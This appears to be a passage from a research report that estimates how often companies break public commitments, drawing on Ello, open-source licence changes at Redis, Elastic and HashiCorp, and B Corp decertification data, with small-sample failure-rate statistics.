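On October 23, 2014, Ello became a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. Its new charter said it must never make money from selling ads or user data, and that any buyer would have to comply with both rules (Ello, 2014). Its investors signed a letter supporting the charter and put in $5.5 million. SiliconANGLE reported that Seth Levine of Foundry Group, which led the investment, wrote that they would build a business without ads or data sales "or we won't build a business".

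Ello overstated its charter's protection when it claimed that the charter made it "legally impossible" for investors to require ads. The Conversation's *Ello's public benefit status won't be enough* pointed out that a supermajority of shareholders could change the charter, and might well do so if it made their shares more valuable. The directors also did not have to put the ad-free model first, only to balance it against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company.

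Ello's new legal form gave its directors more freedom to refuse a sale. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who turned away a rich buyer because it planned to sell ads risked a lawsuit from their shareholders. Ello's directors could justify the refusal by citing the public benefit. Its seven founders reportedly held a majority of the shares, so the investors could not have changed the charter without them. But the founders and investors together could have agreed to remove the promise at any time, and users had no vote.

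Ello planned to fund itself with small payments for extra features, but these apparently did not bring in enough to keep it independent. Its chief executive, Paul Budnitz, left in 2016. In December 2019 Ello merged with Talenthouse and Zooppa, two other online communities for artists and film-makers, to form TLNT Holdings, according to *Ello, Talenthouse and Zooppa merge forging a giant creative agency* (Glenday, 2019).

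H-FARM's *Zooppa, Talenthouse and Ello form TLNT Holdings* describes the group's business as connecting brands with creative people. Ello's early users might have found that uncomfortably close to the advertising industry they had joined Ello to avoid. But while the charter prohibited selling advertising space next to an artist's posts, it did not prohibit helping a brand commission a film from the artist. There is no known case of Ello selling ads or data after the merger, although outsiders would have had trouble detecting a sale of data. It is unclear whether the charter's terms still applied once Ello was part of a larger group.

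In June 2023 Ello's servers began returning errors and never recovered. Members lost nine years of posts, artwork and music, according to a post-mortem by the writer Andy Baio, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Ello?* (2024). Ello's charter had not required the company to stay open or to let people download their work before it closed.

Ello's ban on advertising lasted about 8 years and 8 months without a known breach, and ended only because the network shut down. The case is censored, meaning that we can't observe whether Ello would have broken the promise later. This censoring probably biases the results, because a social network that refuses its industry's main source of income is more likely to run out of money, so keeping the promise may have helped to close the company. A count of broken promises would record Ello as a success, but few of the members who lost their work would agree.

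Baio wrote in the MetaFilter discussion that a decision the founders made before launch had led to a predictable outcome "no matter how many manifestos they published". Other readers took this to mean the founders' decision to accept venture capital, money from funds that expect a company to grow fast and then be sold or listed on a stock exchange. One reader, who had worked with some of the founders, answered that Ello would never have existed without such money, and another thought it had failed the way most consumer start-ups do. There is no sign that the investors ever pushed for ads. If their money did harm, it was more likely because Ello then had to grow large or find a buyer, and the charter did nothing to prevent either.

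### How Redis changed its licence

Redis is a database that holds information in a computer's memory so that programs can reach it quickly. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo released it in 2009 under the BSD licence, which allows almost any use of the code, including selling it. A company called Redis Labs began contributing in 2011 and became the project's sponsor in 2015.

In August 2018 Redis Labs stopped other companies from selling some of its add-ons for the Redis database. Many programmers thought it had changed the licence of Redis itself. On August 22, Redis (2018) told them that the licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD", and antirez, the creator of Redis, gave the same assurance on his blog. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, warned that the promise "may not be ironclad", because at least some contributors had signed an agreement that might let Redis Labs, or a company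 that bought it, change the licence later.

Redis Labs was already under pressure from cloud companies such as Amazon, which sold Redis as a service without having to pay for the code. It was also taking on investors who expected a large return. A $110 million funding round in April 2021 valued it at more than $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Database startup Redis Labs rebrands as … just Redis* (2021). When the company dropped "Labs" from its name that August, Redis (2021) repeated that the database "has always been and will continue to be BSD licensed".

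Runtime's *Big money lines up behind a Redis fork* reported that by early 2024 the company had raised $356 million and many people believed it was preparing to go public. Sanfilippo had stepped down as project leader in 2020. Rowan Trollope, who had been chief executive for about a year, had made neither of the promises.

On March 20, 2024, Redis (2024) announced that new versions would be available under either of two licences. One prohibits selling Redis as a competing service. The other allows a company to offer it as a service only if the company publishes the code of everything it uses to run that service, which few cloud companies would do. Redis acknowledged that the new versions would not be open source under the usual definition, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains, but it did not mention its earlier promises.

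Redis gave two main reasons for changing its license. Most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, which in its view profited from work that Redis had paid for. It also said that keeping the free database separate from the restricted add-ons made development slower and more complicated. A Redis executive later called the change the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google" (ITPro, *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete”*).

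The pressure from cloud companies was real, but Redis already knew about it in 2018. In the same post where it promised to keep the BSD licence, it complained that cloud companies were making hundreds of millions of dollars from code they had not developed. The larger differences in 2024 were how much money investors had put in and who ran the company.

Most users could carry on as before, because the new licences restricted only companies that competed with Redis. Earlier versions also stayed under the BSD licence, so anyone could keep developing them. Eight days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, introduced Valkey, a fork of Redis (a copy that other people develop separately). Madelyn Olson, a former Redis maintainer employed by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, helped create it, and its backers included AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle,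 Ericsson and Snap.

The Linux Foundation presented Valkey as a community project, and several long-standing contributors did join. The fork was also a commercial decision for AWS and Google, which would otherwise have had to pay Redis for new versions or go without them. Microsoft sided with Redis and continued to offer its software under an agreement. *Forking Ahead* (Lorusso, 2025) reports that within a year Valkey also had the support of smaller companies, including Percona, Canonical and Aiven.

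On May 1, 2025, a little over 13 months after the change, Redis added a third option, the AGPL, a true open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, wrote that the 2024 change had "achieved our goal", since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community". Sanfilippo had returned to the company in November 2024 and helped guide the decision.

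After 5 years and 7 months, Redis broke its promise to keep the BSD licence, and it has only partly restored it. The software is open source again, but under the AGPL instead. The difference matters to some users because, as Redis said in 2018, developers at large enterprises had asked it to stop using the AGPL for its add-ons, since company policy did not allow it.

### Elastic, HashiCorp and the projects that kept their licences

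Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, had gone through the same sequence three years earlier. Its founder and chief executive, Shay Banon, wrote in *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), "We will remain an open source company." That April Elastic went further, writing that it had not changed the licence of its existing open-source code "and we never will", according to AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*. AWS competed with Elastic and had good reason to embarrass it, but Peter Zaitsev, a co-founder of Percona, also remembered the promise and said it had been important to many contributors, InfoQ (2021) reported.

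On January 14, 2021, two years and nine months after the April promise, Banon (2021) announced in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that new versions would no longer be under an open-source licence. In a second post, Elastic's *Amazon*, he wrote that Amazon's behaviour had "forced us to take this step". He accused Amazon of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark since 2015 and of confusing customers about who ran its service. AWS replied that it "didn't make them do anything" and that Elastic simply wanted a larger business.

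Elastic had a somewhat better excuse than Redis. Amazon's service was already three years old when Elastic made its promise, but in 2019 Amazon also began distributing its own version of the software, and the two companies went to court over the trademark. Elastic later added a footnote to the page containing the promise, and AWS quoted the words "circumstances have changed" from it. The footnote in effect added a condition to a promise that contained the word "never".

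Amazon turned its version of Elasticsearch into a full fork, OpenSearch, in April 2021. Elastic added the AGPL on August 29, 2024, more than three and a half years after the licence change, according to Willison's *Elasticsearch is open source, again*. Elastic was then keeping its broad promise to be an open-source company again, but not its promise about the original licence. Banon denied that the change had been a mistake and wrote in Elastic's announcement that "while it was painful, it worked".

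Programmers often describe the right to fork as protection against a company that goes back on its word. It protected users of Redis and Elasticsearch, who could move to a free copy with well-funded backers, but it did not deter either company from breaking its promise. Banon of Elastic and Trollope of Redis both counted it as a success that Amazon now had to maintain its own copy.

HashiCorp, which makes the cloud-management tool Terraform, had told contributors it was committed to a free and open-source licence for its non-commercial software. In August 2023, 11 years after its founding, it adopted a licence that restricted competitors. Users and rival companies forked Terraform as OpenTofu, which joined the Linux Foundation that September. In April 2024, IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion, and HashiCorp had not restored the old licence when the sale closed in February 2025. It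 is unclear when HashiCorp first made the commitment, so this case cannot be used to measure how long such promises last.

Linux and the database PostgreSQL have kept their licences since the 1990s. Thousands of people own the copyright in parts of Linux, and many of them would have to agree to any change of licence. PostgreSQL's licence is as permissive as the one Redis used, and several companies sell proprietary versions of the database, but none controls the main project. Neither project has a single owner who could gain much by restricting it, so users have never had to rely on an owner's promise.

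| Organisation | Ownership | Promise | First breach | Time elapsed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ello | Founders and venture investors, later merged | Never sell ads or user data, October 2014 | None known | 8 years 8 months, until it closed | Kept until closure |
| Signal | Nonprofit | No ads or trade in personal data, February 2018 | None known | Over 8 years so far | Kept |
| Mozilla | Owned by a nonprofit | Never sell personal data, start date unclear | Withdrawn, February 2025 | Unknown | Broken |
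| Elastic | Listed on the stock market from October 2018 | Never change the licence of existing open-source code, April 2018 | January 2021 | 2 years 9 months | Broken, partly restored |
| Redis | Venture-backed | Always keep the BSD licence, August 2018 | March 2024 | 5 years 7 months | Broken, partly restored |
| HashiCorp | Listed on the stock market from December 2021 | Keep an open-source licence, start date unclear | August 2023 | Unknown | Broken |

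Four of these six promises failed, but this sample can't show how often such promises fail in general. The three licence cases are well known because the companies changed their licences. VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch* names two more companies that did so, MongoDB in 2018 and CockroachDB in 2019. Nobody seems to track companies that kept their promises about licences.

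### Ownership and the need for money

Nonprofits and closely held companies look more reliable than investor-owned ones if Wikipedia and Craigslist are included, though neither made a founding pledge. One plausible reason is that the structure of these organisations protects their principles, because nobody can buy a controlling stake. Another is that they need less money, so they are seldom tempted to abandon those principles.

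Craigslist's history suggests that owners' control of a company is hard to separate from its finances. eBay bought a minority stake in Craigslist in 2004, and four years later Craigslist's controlling shareholders adopted a "poison pill", which would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, describes this as an attempt to keep the site mission-driven and to stop eBay from making more money out of it. A Delaware court struck down the poison pill in 2010, ruling that directors of a for-profit company could not use it to put the site's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. But the controlling shareholders still held most of the shares, so Craigslist carried on much as before, and it bought back eBay's stake in 2015. They had been able to keep their majority because the site made a profit with only a few dozen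 employees and never had to sell new shares to pay its bills.

Wikipedia is also cheap to run for its size, since volunteers write the articles. Mozilla has the same kind of nonprofit owner but a much more expensive product, and most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. It has looked for other income, including from advertising, and it is the nonprofit that withdrew its promise. Ello had a strong charter but too little revenue. In these four cases, the need for money seems to explain whether the promise was kept at least as well as the legal structure does.

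Signal is evidence against this, because it has still not turned to advertising even though it is expensive to run. In 2023 it estimated that its costs would soon reach about $50 million a year. Its nonprofit form may be part of the reason it has no ads, but Acton's money may be too. WhatsApp, Acton's earlier company, also had no ads at the same point after its sale to Facebook, so comparing the two does not yet show a difference.

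Companies with a binding mission can still attract investors. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, assembled data on all of Delaware's public benefit corporations and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional companies. Part of the reason is that some investors want to support social goals. Investment in these companies rises when venture firms raise funds dedicated to those goals, and falls after states adopt policies against social or environmental investing. A founder who depends on sympathetic investors may therefore find fewer of them in the next funding round. Most public benefit corporations can also make money in the ways usual for their industry, which Ello's charter did not allow.

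Founders also choose their own structure. Someone with modest costs and no wish to sell can set up a nonprofit or keep most of the shares, while someone who needs hundreds of millions of dollars usually has to accept investors. So even if nonprofits kept more promises in a large sample, that would not prove that their structure was the reason. A fairer test would compare organisations that have different owners but similar costs and products, such as browsers or messaging apps, but very few such organisations exist. The existing cases show that a nonprofit may withdraw a promise and that a venture-backed company may keep one until it closes, but not how often either happens.

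## How often do companies give up B Corp certification or benefit corporation status?

B Lab, a US nonprofit, has certified companies as B Corps for their social and environmental performance since 2007. It publishes data on current B Corps and many former ones, so the record of who made the commitment is closer to complete than it is for any set of promises by technology companies. Most of these B Corps are small, and food producers and consultancies outnumber software firms.

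B Corp certification and benefit corporation status are easy to confuse because their names are similar and B Lab promoted both. Certification is a private contract that a company has to renew, while benefit corporation status is a legal form that a company adopts in its charter and normally keeps until its shareholders vote to drop it.

A company can be a certified B Corp without being a benefit corporation, or the reverse. In July 2020, the United States had about 5,400 benefit corporations and 1,280 certified B Corps, according to *Losing Their Religion* (Cao, 2020), a doctoral thesis on why companies leave the B Corp movement. Most benefit corporations were therefore not certified. The contraceptive start-up Cadence OTC, for example, chose only the legal form, according to Modern Retail (2025).

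### How a company earns and loses the certificate

For most of its history, B Lab certified companies that scored at least 80 out of 200 on its B Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about governance, workers, the community, the environment and customers. One question was what percentage of the company its full-time workers own, excluding founders and executives (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025, *Durability of the B Corp Certification*). Only the total counted, so a company could make up for a weak environmental record by treating its workers well.

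B Lab checked applicants' documents and chose about 10% of applicants for a closer review. Successful applicants then signed a contract with B Lab. The contract covers renewal, transparency and legal requirements as well as performance, according to A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification*.

Companies had to renew their B Corp certification every two years until July 2018, and every three years after that. At each renewal, a company retook the assessment, often a stricter version, and had 90 days to raise its score if it fell short. A company that changed owners had to recertify within 90 days of the sale. B Lab also required certified corporations to become benefit corporations if their state offered that form. The deadline was four years after the state's law took effect or two years after the company first certified, whichever was later.

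Decertification can therefore mean that a company chose not to renew, failed the assessment, missed the legal deadline, closed or merged with another company. None of these is necessarily a broken pledge. For example, a company that leaves at the end of its term never promised to stay certified forever. A company can also start treating its workers worse and keep its certificate until the next assessment. The counts measure how often companies stopped renewing a public commitment, not how often they acted against one.

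B Lab has since replaced the points system. According to B Lab's *Guide to B Corp Recertification*, existing B Corps have been certifying against new standards since February 2026. Companies must now show a positive impact "across the board" (B Lab, *20 Years of the B Corp Movement, Part Two*), so a high score in one area no longer makes up for a low one in another. All the counts below come from the older system.

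### How many companies have left

Steiner and colleagues counted 7,598 companies that had certified by the end of 2022. Of these, 1,849, or 24%, no longer had the certificate. Of the companies that had left, 70% were still in business, 25% had closed, and 5% had merged or gone through a major reorganisation.

About 1,294 companies, or 17% of all those that ever certified, therefore gave up the certificate and stayed in business. Another 6% closed, and about 1% merged or reorganised. The 17% is the more useful figure for predicting whether a surviving company will keep its commitment. It may be slightly too low, because Steiner and colleagues recorded whether each company existed when they checked, and some of the closed companies may have dropped the certificate before going out of business.

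Earlier counts gave similar results. Yeuseung Kim's *Certified corporate social responsibility* (2021) found that 23.7% of 4,061 companies had left by early 2020. Peprah and Baker's *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns* (2025) found 25% in a later version of the same data. Fox and Ilardi's *Analysis of the B Corporation Small and Medium-Sized Enterprise Pipeline*, a student project for B Lab based on the organisation's own records, found that 20% of companies in the United States and Canada had left by March 2017. Cao's figure for American companies is much higher, at 39%.

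| Study | Companies ever certified | Counted up to | Had left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Ilardi | 1,482 in the United States and Canada | March 2017 | 298 | 20% |
| Cao | 2,026 in the United States | December 2019 | 792 | 39% |
| Kim | 4,061 worldwide | Early 2020 | About 960 | 24% |
| Peprah and Baker | 4,187 worldwide | 2020 | 1,026 | 25% |
| Steiner and colleagues | 7,598 worldwide | December 2022 | 1,849 | 24% |

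Cao's figure is higher mainly because B Lab's data leave out many companies that left early. B Lab's public directory lists only current members, and until February 2019 the data it shared with researchers also covered only current members. Cao found companies that were no longer listed by searching old B Lab reports and archived copies of the directory.

B Lab's data for December 2019 covered 1,749 American companies, about 277 fewer than Cao found. Without those 277, Cao's count would fall to about 515 leavers among 1,749 companies, or 29%, almost the same as the 30% that Peprah and Baker calculated for North America from B Lab's data.

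The other studies in the table relied on B Lab's records, so they probably undercount the companies that left. For instance, Steiner and colleagues report that 44 companies certified in 2007, but B Lab named 82 founding companies from that year. Adding Cao's 277 missing American companies to Steiner and colleagues' count would raise the share that left from 24% to 27%, and companies from other countries may be missing too.

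Cao's method can also overcount departures, because it treats every company missing from B Lab's data as having left. Cao looked for companies that had only changed their names, but may not have caught all of them.

### Whether leaving has become less common

Steiner and colleagues conclude that decertification is declining. They grouped companies by the year they first certified and compared how many in each group were still certified at the end of 2022. The newest groups will almost always look best in this comparison, because companies that certified in 2020, 2021 or 2022 were still in their first three-year term and had not yet had to renew.

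The number of companies that had ever certified grew from 4,061 in Kim's count to 7,598 in Steiner's less than three years later, so about 3,500 of the companies in Steiner's count, almost half, were new. If none of the new companies had left, all 1,849 departures would have come from the original 4,061, or 46% of them. If a tenth of the new companies had left, perhaps because they closed or changed owners, the share of older companies that left would be 37%. These are rough estimates, since B Lab may have filled some gaps in its data between the two counts. But they suggest that the overall share stayed at 24% only because so many new companies joined.

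Cao's yearly figures for the United States are a fairer test, and they show departures falling from 12% of certified companies in 2012 to 8% in 2015 and 7% in 2017. Most of this fall came by 2015, so it is weak evidence about the years when membership grew fastest. Later yearly rates are hard to compare with these because certification terms changed to three years in 2018. With fewer companies up for renewal each year, fewer would leave even if they were no more willing to renew.

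Calculating the rate per term avoids this problem. Cao's data contain 3,643 completed certifications, of which 2,026 were companies' first and 1,617 were renewals. Over the same period, 792 companies left. So when a company's term ended, it left about 33% of the time and otherwise renewed. Cao reports a lower figure, 22%, because that calculation includes terms still running at the end of 2019. The higher rate fits an earlier check by Cao and two colleagues, which found that 34% of the B Corps listed in April 2014 were no longer listed in January 2017.

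If a third of companies left at the end of every term, 45% would remain after two renewals and 30% after three. The founding companies seem to have stayed at a higher rate. According to Peprah and Baker, Kim found that nearly 70% of a group of companies, apparently the original B Corps of 2007, remained certified after four or five rounds. But if B Lab's data omit about half of that first group, and most of the missing companies left, the true figure is much lower.

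### Which companies leave

Small companies leave more often than large ones in every study that compared them. Fox and Ilardi found that 40% of the companies that left had revenue under $150,000 a year, compared with 17% of those still certified. Peprah and Baker found no departures among the 48 companies with at least 1,000 employees.

Cost is one likely reason. In 2020 a company with sales of $150,000 paid B Lab about $1,000 a year, or 0.7% of its sales, while a company with sales of $750 million paid $50,000, or about 0.007%. A small firm also has fewer people to spare for the paperwork. Fox and Ilardi suggest that small companies that certified quickly also had less invested in staying certified, because they probably hadn't changed much to qualify.

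Steiner and colleagues say that younger companies are more likely to leave, but give no rates by age. Cao found no significant effect of age after allowing for the number of employees and other differences. Young companies tend to be small, so their size may explain most of the pattern.

A company's assessment score doesn't predict well whether it will leave. Kim found that certified companies had higher scores on average than those that left. Fox and Ilardi found almost no difference, apart from the 12% of leavers whose recorded scores were below 80. Peprah and Baker found that, outside the United States, the companies that left had scored higher than those that stayed. In Cao's analysis, ten extra points reduced the odds of leaving by only about 6%. Most companies that left had comfortably passed their last recorded assessment, although they might have failed the next one.

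The studies seem to disagree about companies that have renewed several times. Kim found that companies were especially likely to recertify after their third renewal, perhaps because the process had become routine. Fox and Ilardi found a lower risk of decertification after the second renewal. But Peprah and Baker write that companies with three or more certifications are "more likely to decertify voluntarily".

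Peprah and Baker write at one point that repeated certification made companies more likely to leave, but the figures in their results table suggest the opposite. They also argue that experienced companies leave voluntarily, because a company that has passed three times knows how to pass again, so if it leaves, it probably chose to. That is plausible, but B Lab's data do not record why any company left.

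Comparing companies by how many times they have certified is also flawed. A company adds to its total by staying, so companies with four certifications will look loyal whatever their reason for staying. Cao instead compared companies at each renewal and found that the number of earlier renewals made no significant difference. The evidence that companies grow more committed with each renewal is therefore fairly weak. Peprah and Baker also cite Kim's finding that 65% of departures came after the first term, but many companies had not been certified long enough to leave any later. In Cao's data, only 431 of the 2,026 companies ever earned a third certification.

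A change of owner had the largest effect Cao measured, multiplying the odds of leaving by 19. That would raise a 22% chance of leaving to about 84%. The estimate is uncertain because only about 1% of the terms in the data involved a sale or other change of control. White Dog Coffee left after its founder handed it over in 2009, while the countertop maker IceStone stayed certified after its founders sold it in 2011. A new owner may see little value in a commitment that someone else made. The owner also has to decide within B Lab's 90-day deadline, during a busy period when giving up the certificate is easier than renewing it.

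### Why Etsy and Dr. Bronner's left

*Are you truly sustainable* (2022), a Birkbeck seminar summary, lists three main reasons for leaving that appear in earlier research: the cost of certifying, no gain in income, and the complexity of the process. A company can leave for any of these reasons without changing how it treats workers or the environment. One Oregon cider maker, who had never certified, told Fox and Ilardi that the business would follow much the same values anyway but would not pay for the certificate until customers cared about it.

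Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, gave up its B Corp certification because of the legal requirement. It first certified in May 2012. Delaware, where Etsy was incorporated, introduced public benefit corporations in August 2013, which gave Etsy until August 2017 to become one. By then Etsy had gone public. B Lab offered to extend the deadline to the end of 2019, but Etsy announced in November 2017 that it would not convert and would give up its certification. Cao reports that Etsy cited difficulties with its corporate structure.

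Converting would have been hard for Etsy, because Delaware then required approval by two-thirds of a company's shares, and a listed company has many shareholders, who change constantly. But the legal form would also have been the hardest part of the commitment for later management to undo. Etsy's departure shows that it would not write its social aims into its charter, but not that it had abandoned them. Few other companies seem to have left to avoid converting. Cao found that companies in states with a benefit corporation law were not significantly more likely to leave than companies elsewhere.

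The soap maker Dr. Bronner's gave up its B Corp certification because it thought B Lab's standards were too low. FoodPrint's *Dr. Bronner’s dumped its B Corp certification* reports that the company certified in 2015, had almost $200 million in revenue in 2023, and pays above a living wage. Raconteur describes it as widely considered the highest-scoring B Corp in the world.

In 2022 B Lab certified Nespresso, the coffee company owned by Nestlé. The Los Angeles Times' *B Corp certification process questioned from inside its ranks* (2023) reports that more than 30 B Corps and business groups, including Dr. Bronner's, signed a letter accusing Nespresso of an "abysmal track record on human rights". In early 2025 Dr. Bronner's announced that it would not renew its certification when it expired later that year. B Lab published its new standards in April, and Dr. Bronner's (2025) called them a great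 improvement but still not enough to prevent greenwashing, meaning a false appearance of social or environmental responsibility.

Dr. Bronner's benefits from looking stricter than its competitors, and this account of why it left is largely its own. But it had campaigned for higher standards for several years while still certified, and had no obvious trouble meeting the existing ones. In a count of departures, it looks the same as a company that stopped caring about its workers, while Nespresso's certification counts as a commitment kept, which Dr. Bronner's would dispute. Scrumbles, a British pet food company, left at about the same time and complained that the certificate had become a "marketing badge".

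B Lab's new standards may satisfy some of these critics, but they could also cause more companies to leave or fail. It will take time to find out, because some companies may not face the new requirements until late 2027. According to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*, B Lab gave companies due to renew in 2026 an extra 12 months. The more than 10,700 certified companies counted in B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* therefore probably include many that have yet to renew under the new standards.

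### How a company gives up benefit corporation status

Benefit corporation status has no renewal date, so a company keeps it without having to do anything. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a benefit corporation's directors must balance the stated public benefit, the shareholders' interests and the interests of other people the company affects, as Ello's directors had to. Faegre Drinker's *New amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* sets out this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all used some version of this legal form.

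A company can give up benefit corporation status by amending its charter or by merging into an ordinary company. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to approve either step, as Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) shows. On July 16, 2020, the governor signed a bill that removed this rule, according to Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020). A simple majority is now enough unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold, JD Supra explains.

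Suppose the founders of a public benefit corporation own 40 of its 100 voting shares and outside investors own the other 60. The old rule required a two-thirds vote, or at least 67 shares, to drop the public benefit, so the founders could block the change. Now 51 shares are enough, and the investors can outvote them. Founders who control the board can still block the change, because the board must approve it before shareholders vote. Founders who expect to lose that control could protect the mission by writing the two-thirds rule into the charter.

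Delaware's old threshold applied in both directions, so it also made it hard for an ordinary company to become a public benefit corporation, as Etsy would have found. Supporters of the form wanted more companies to adopt it, according to Morrison Foerster (2020), and legislators did not lower the threshold to help companies leave. Almost all other states with such laws also required a larger majority for these changes, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020).

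Only shareholders can sue a Delaware benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the three interests. Under section 367 of the state's corporation law, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The directors must consider the interests of workers, customers and neighbours, but these groups cannot sue under this rule or vote on whether the company remains a benefit corporation, just as Ello's users could not.

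By default, a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report only to its shareholders, only every two years, and by a method it chooses. Outsiders may therefore not learn how it is pursuing its stated benefit, and often can't tell whether it has met its reporting duty. Practical Law (2020) notes that a company can commit itself in its charter to public reports, annual reports or an independent standard. Cao describes benefit corporation laws in general as requiring public reports measured against an independent standard, which would let outsiders notice when a report is missing.

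The studies of B Corps track certification, so they can't show how often companies give up benefit corporation status, and their 24% figure is a poor substitute. That status probably lasts longer than certification in companies that stay in business, because a certified company has to take an assessment and pay a fee to stay certified, while a benefit corporation has to hold a vote to give up its status. A national rate would also be hard to calculate because, as Cao notes, some state offices don't know exactly how many benefit corporations they have.

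Delaware would be a better place to start, because Chen and Mezzanotti's data already cover all of its public benefit corporations. A company that drops this status has to file an amendment or a merger document with the state, so a researcher could follow each company from the year it adopted the status. The researcher would need to count companies whose shareholders voted to drop the public benefit separately from those that lost it when a larger company bought them.

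## What failure rate do the cases support once biased selection is allowed for?

About a fifth of the voluntary acquisition pledges failed within five years, and nearly three quarters failed within ten. These figures come from only 11 companies, so the true rates could be quite different. The samples of enforceable promises and founding pledges are even smaller. The B Corp dataset is much larger, but it records lapsed certificates rather than broken promises.

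Each group needs its own estimate, because a combined rate would depend mainly on how many acquisitions someone happened to collect. For the first three groups, the combined rate would be 13 broken promises out of 20, or 65%.

### Estimating a rate from a few cases

If companies broke k out of n promises, k/n is a poor estimate of the failure rate when n is small. For example, the FTC judged all four of its vertical merger remedies successful, which would imply that such remedies never fail.

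Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the failure rate as (k+1)/(n+2), which adds one failed promise and one kept promise to those observed. For the FTC's four remedies, it gives 1/6, or 17%.

The rule assumes that every promise has the same chance of failing and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. It also assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. These assumptions also give a 95% interval, a range with a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

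A larger sample with the same share of broken promises would hardly change the estimate but would make it much more precise. Eight broken promises out of ten would give an estimate of 75%, with an interval of 48% to 94%, while 80 out of 100 would give 79%, with an interval of 71% to 87%.

The blog Entropic Thoughts describes a similar interval, the Agresti-Coull interval, that is easy to work out by hand. For k broken promises out of n, the estimated proportion is p = (k+2)/(n+4). The interval runs two standard errors either side of p, where the standard error is the square root of p(1−p)/(n+4). For eight broken promises out of 11, this gives 42% to 91%, almost the same as the 43% to 90% from Laplace's assumptions.

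### Estimates at two, five and ten years

The table applies Laplace's rule to the promises with known starting dates. WhatsApp counts as one failure, dated to its first breach in August 2016. Arm's and Fitbit's promises count as kept, Arm's because SoftBank honoured it to the end and Fitbit's because nobody has reported a breach.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
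| Voluntary acquisition pledges | 1 of 11 broken: 15% (2–38%) | 2 of 11: 23% (5–48%) | 8 of 11 so far: 69% (43–90%) |
| Enforceable acquisition promises | 1 of 3: 40% (7–81%) | 1 of 3: 40% (7–81%) | No evidence |
| Founding pledges | 0 of 4: 17% (1–52%) | 1 of 4: 33% (5–72%) | 2 of 4 so far: 50% (15–85%) |
| B Corp certification, three-year terms | Few departures | About 33% have left | About 70% have left |

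The estimated ten-year failure rate for voluntary acquisition pledges is probably too low. Red Hat's promise is eight years old, and the last firm evidence about Supercell's promise is from early 2025. If both fail before their tenth anniversaries, the count becomes 10 failures out of 11 and the estimate rises to 85%.

The usual correction for censoring also gives a higher failure rate. GitHub lost its independence 7 years and 2 months after the promise, which left four of the 11 promises (36%) unbroken at that age. Red Hat and Supercell then drop out of the calculation, leaving only DoubleClick and LinkedIn. DoubleClick's promise failed in its tenth year, so the estimated share still unbroken halves to 18%. By this method, 82% of the promises fail within ten years, but the drop from 36% to 18% depends on just two companies.

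The three enforceable promises are too few to show whether enforcement helps. The interval for their failure rate covers most of the possible range, and counting Fitbit's promise as broken would raise the estimate from 40% to 60%. The Stelco case is well known because Canada sued U.S. Steel, so including it probably overstates how often enforceable promises fail.

The founding pledges in the table are those of Ello, Signal, Elastic and Redis. If we add Mozilla and HashiCorp, whose starting dates are unclear, four of the six pledges were broken, which gives an estimated failure rate of 63% with no time limit. The three licence cases are famous because they failed. Without them, one of the remaining three pledges failed, and the estimate falls to 40%.

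The B Corp figures are based on Cao's finding that companies left at the end of about a third of their terms, and on the assumption that the same share would leave at each renewal under today's three-year terms. The figures also include companies that closed or merged.

A large sample narrows the interval but doesn't make the data more accurate. The interval for the 7,598 companies that Steiner and colleagues counted is only 23% to 25%, which allows for chance but not for the departed companies that Cao found missing from B Lab's data.

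### Why the yearly risk is not constant

Forecasters often convert a failure rate into a yearly risk, h. If h stays constant, the share of promises still unbroken after t years is (1−h)^t. If h is 4%, about 82% of promises last five years (0.96^5) and about 66% last ten (0.96^10).

The acquisition pledges had a roughly 4% risk of failing in each of their first five years. A researcher who knew only about those years would have expected a third of the pledges to fail within ten years, but at least 73% did.

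The promises failed at a higher rate after their first five years. During those five years, the 11 promises were observed for a combined total of about 49 years and two failed, a rate of 4% a year. After that, they were observed for a combined total of about 24 more years and six failed, a rate of 25% a year. Eight failures are too few to measure either rate well, but they don't fit a constant risk well.

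One likely reason is that promises tend to fail after particular events, such as a sale, a funding round or a change of leadership. Suppose a promise has a 2% chance of failing in an ordinary year and a 50% chance in the year a new chief executive arrives. If one arrives in the sixth year, the chance that the promise has failed rises from 10% after five years to 55% after six, a jump that an average yearly risk would not show.

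B Corps also tend to leave when their certification term is ending. Nguyen, in a thesis on the movement, reports that at least 930 companies had lost their certification by April 2019. Steiner and colleagues' later count implies about 250 further departures a year up to the end of 2022, or between 4% and 11% of the membership. But a company that certified last month is very unlikely to leave this year, while one whose term is about to end has perhaps a one-in-three chance of leaving.

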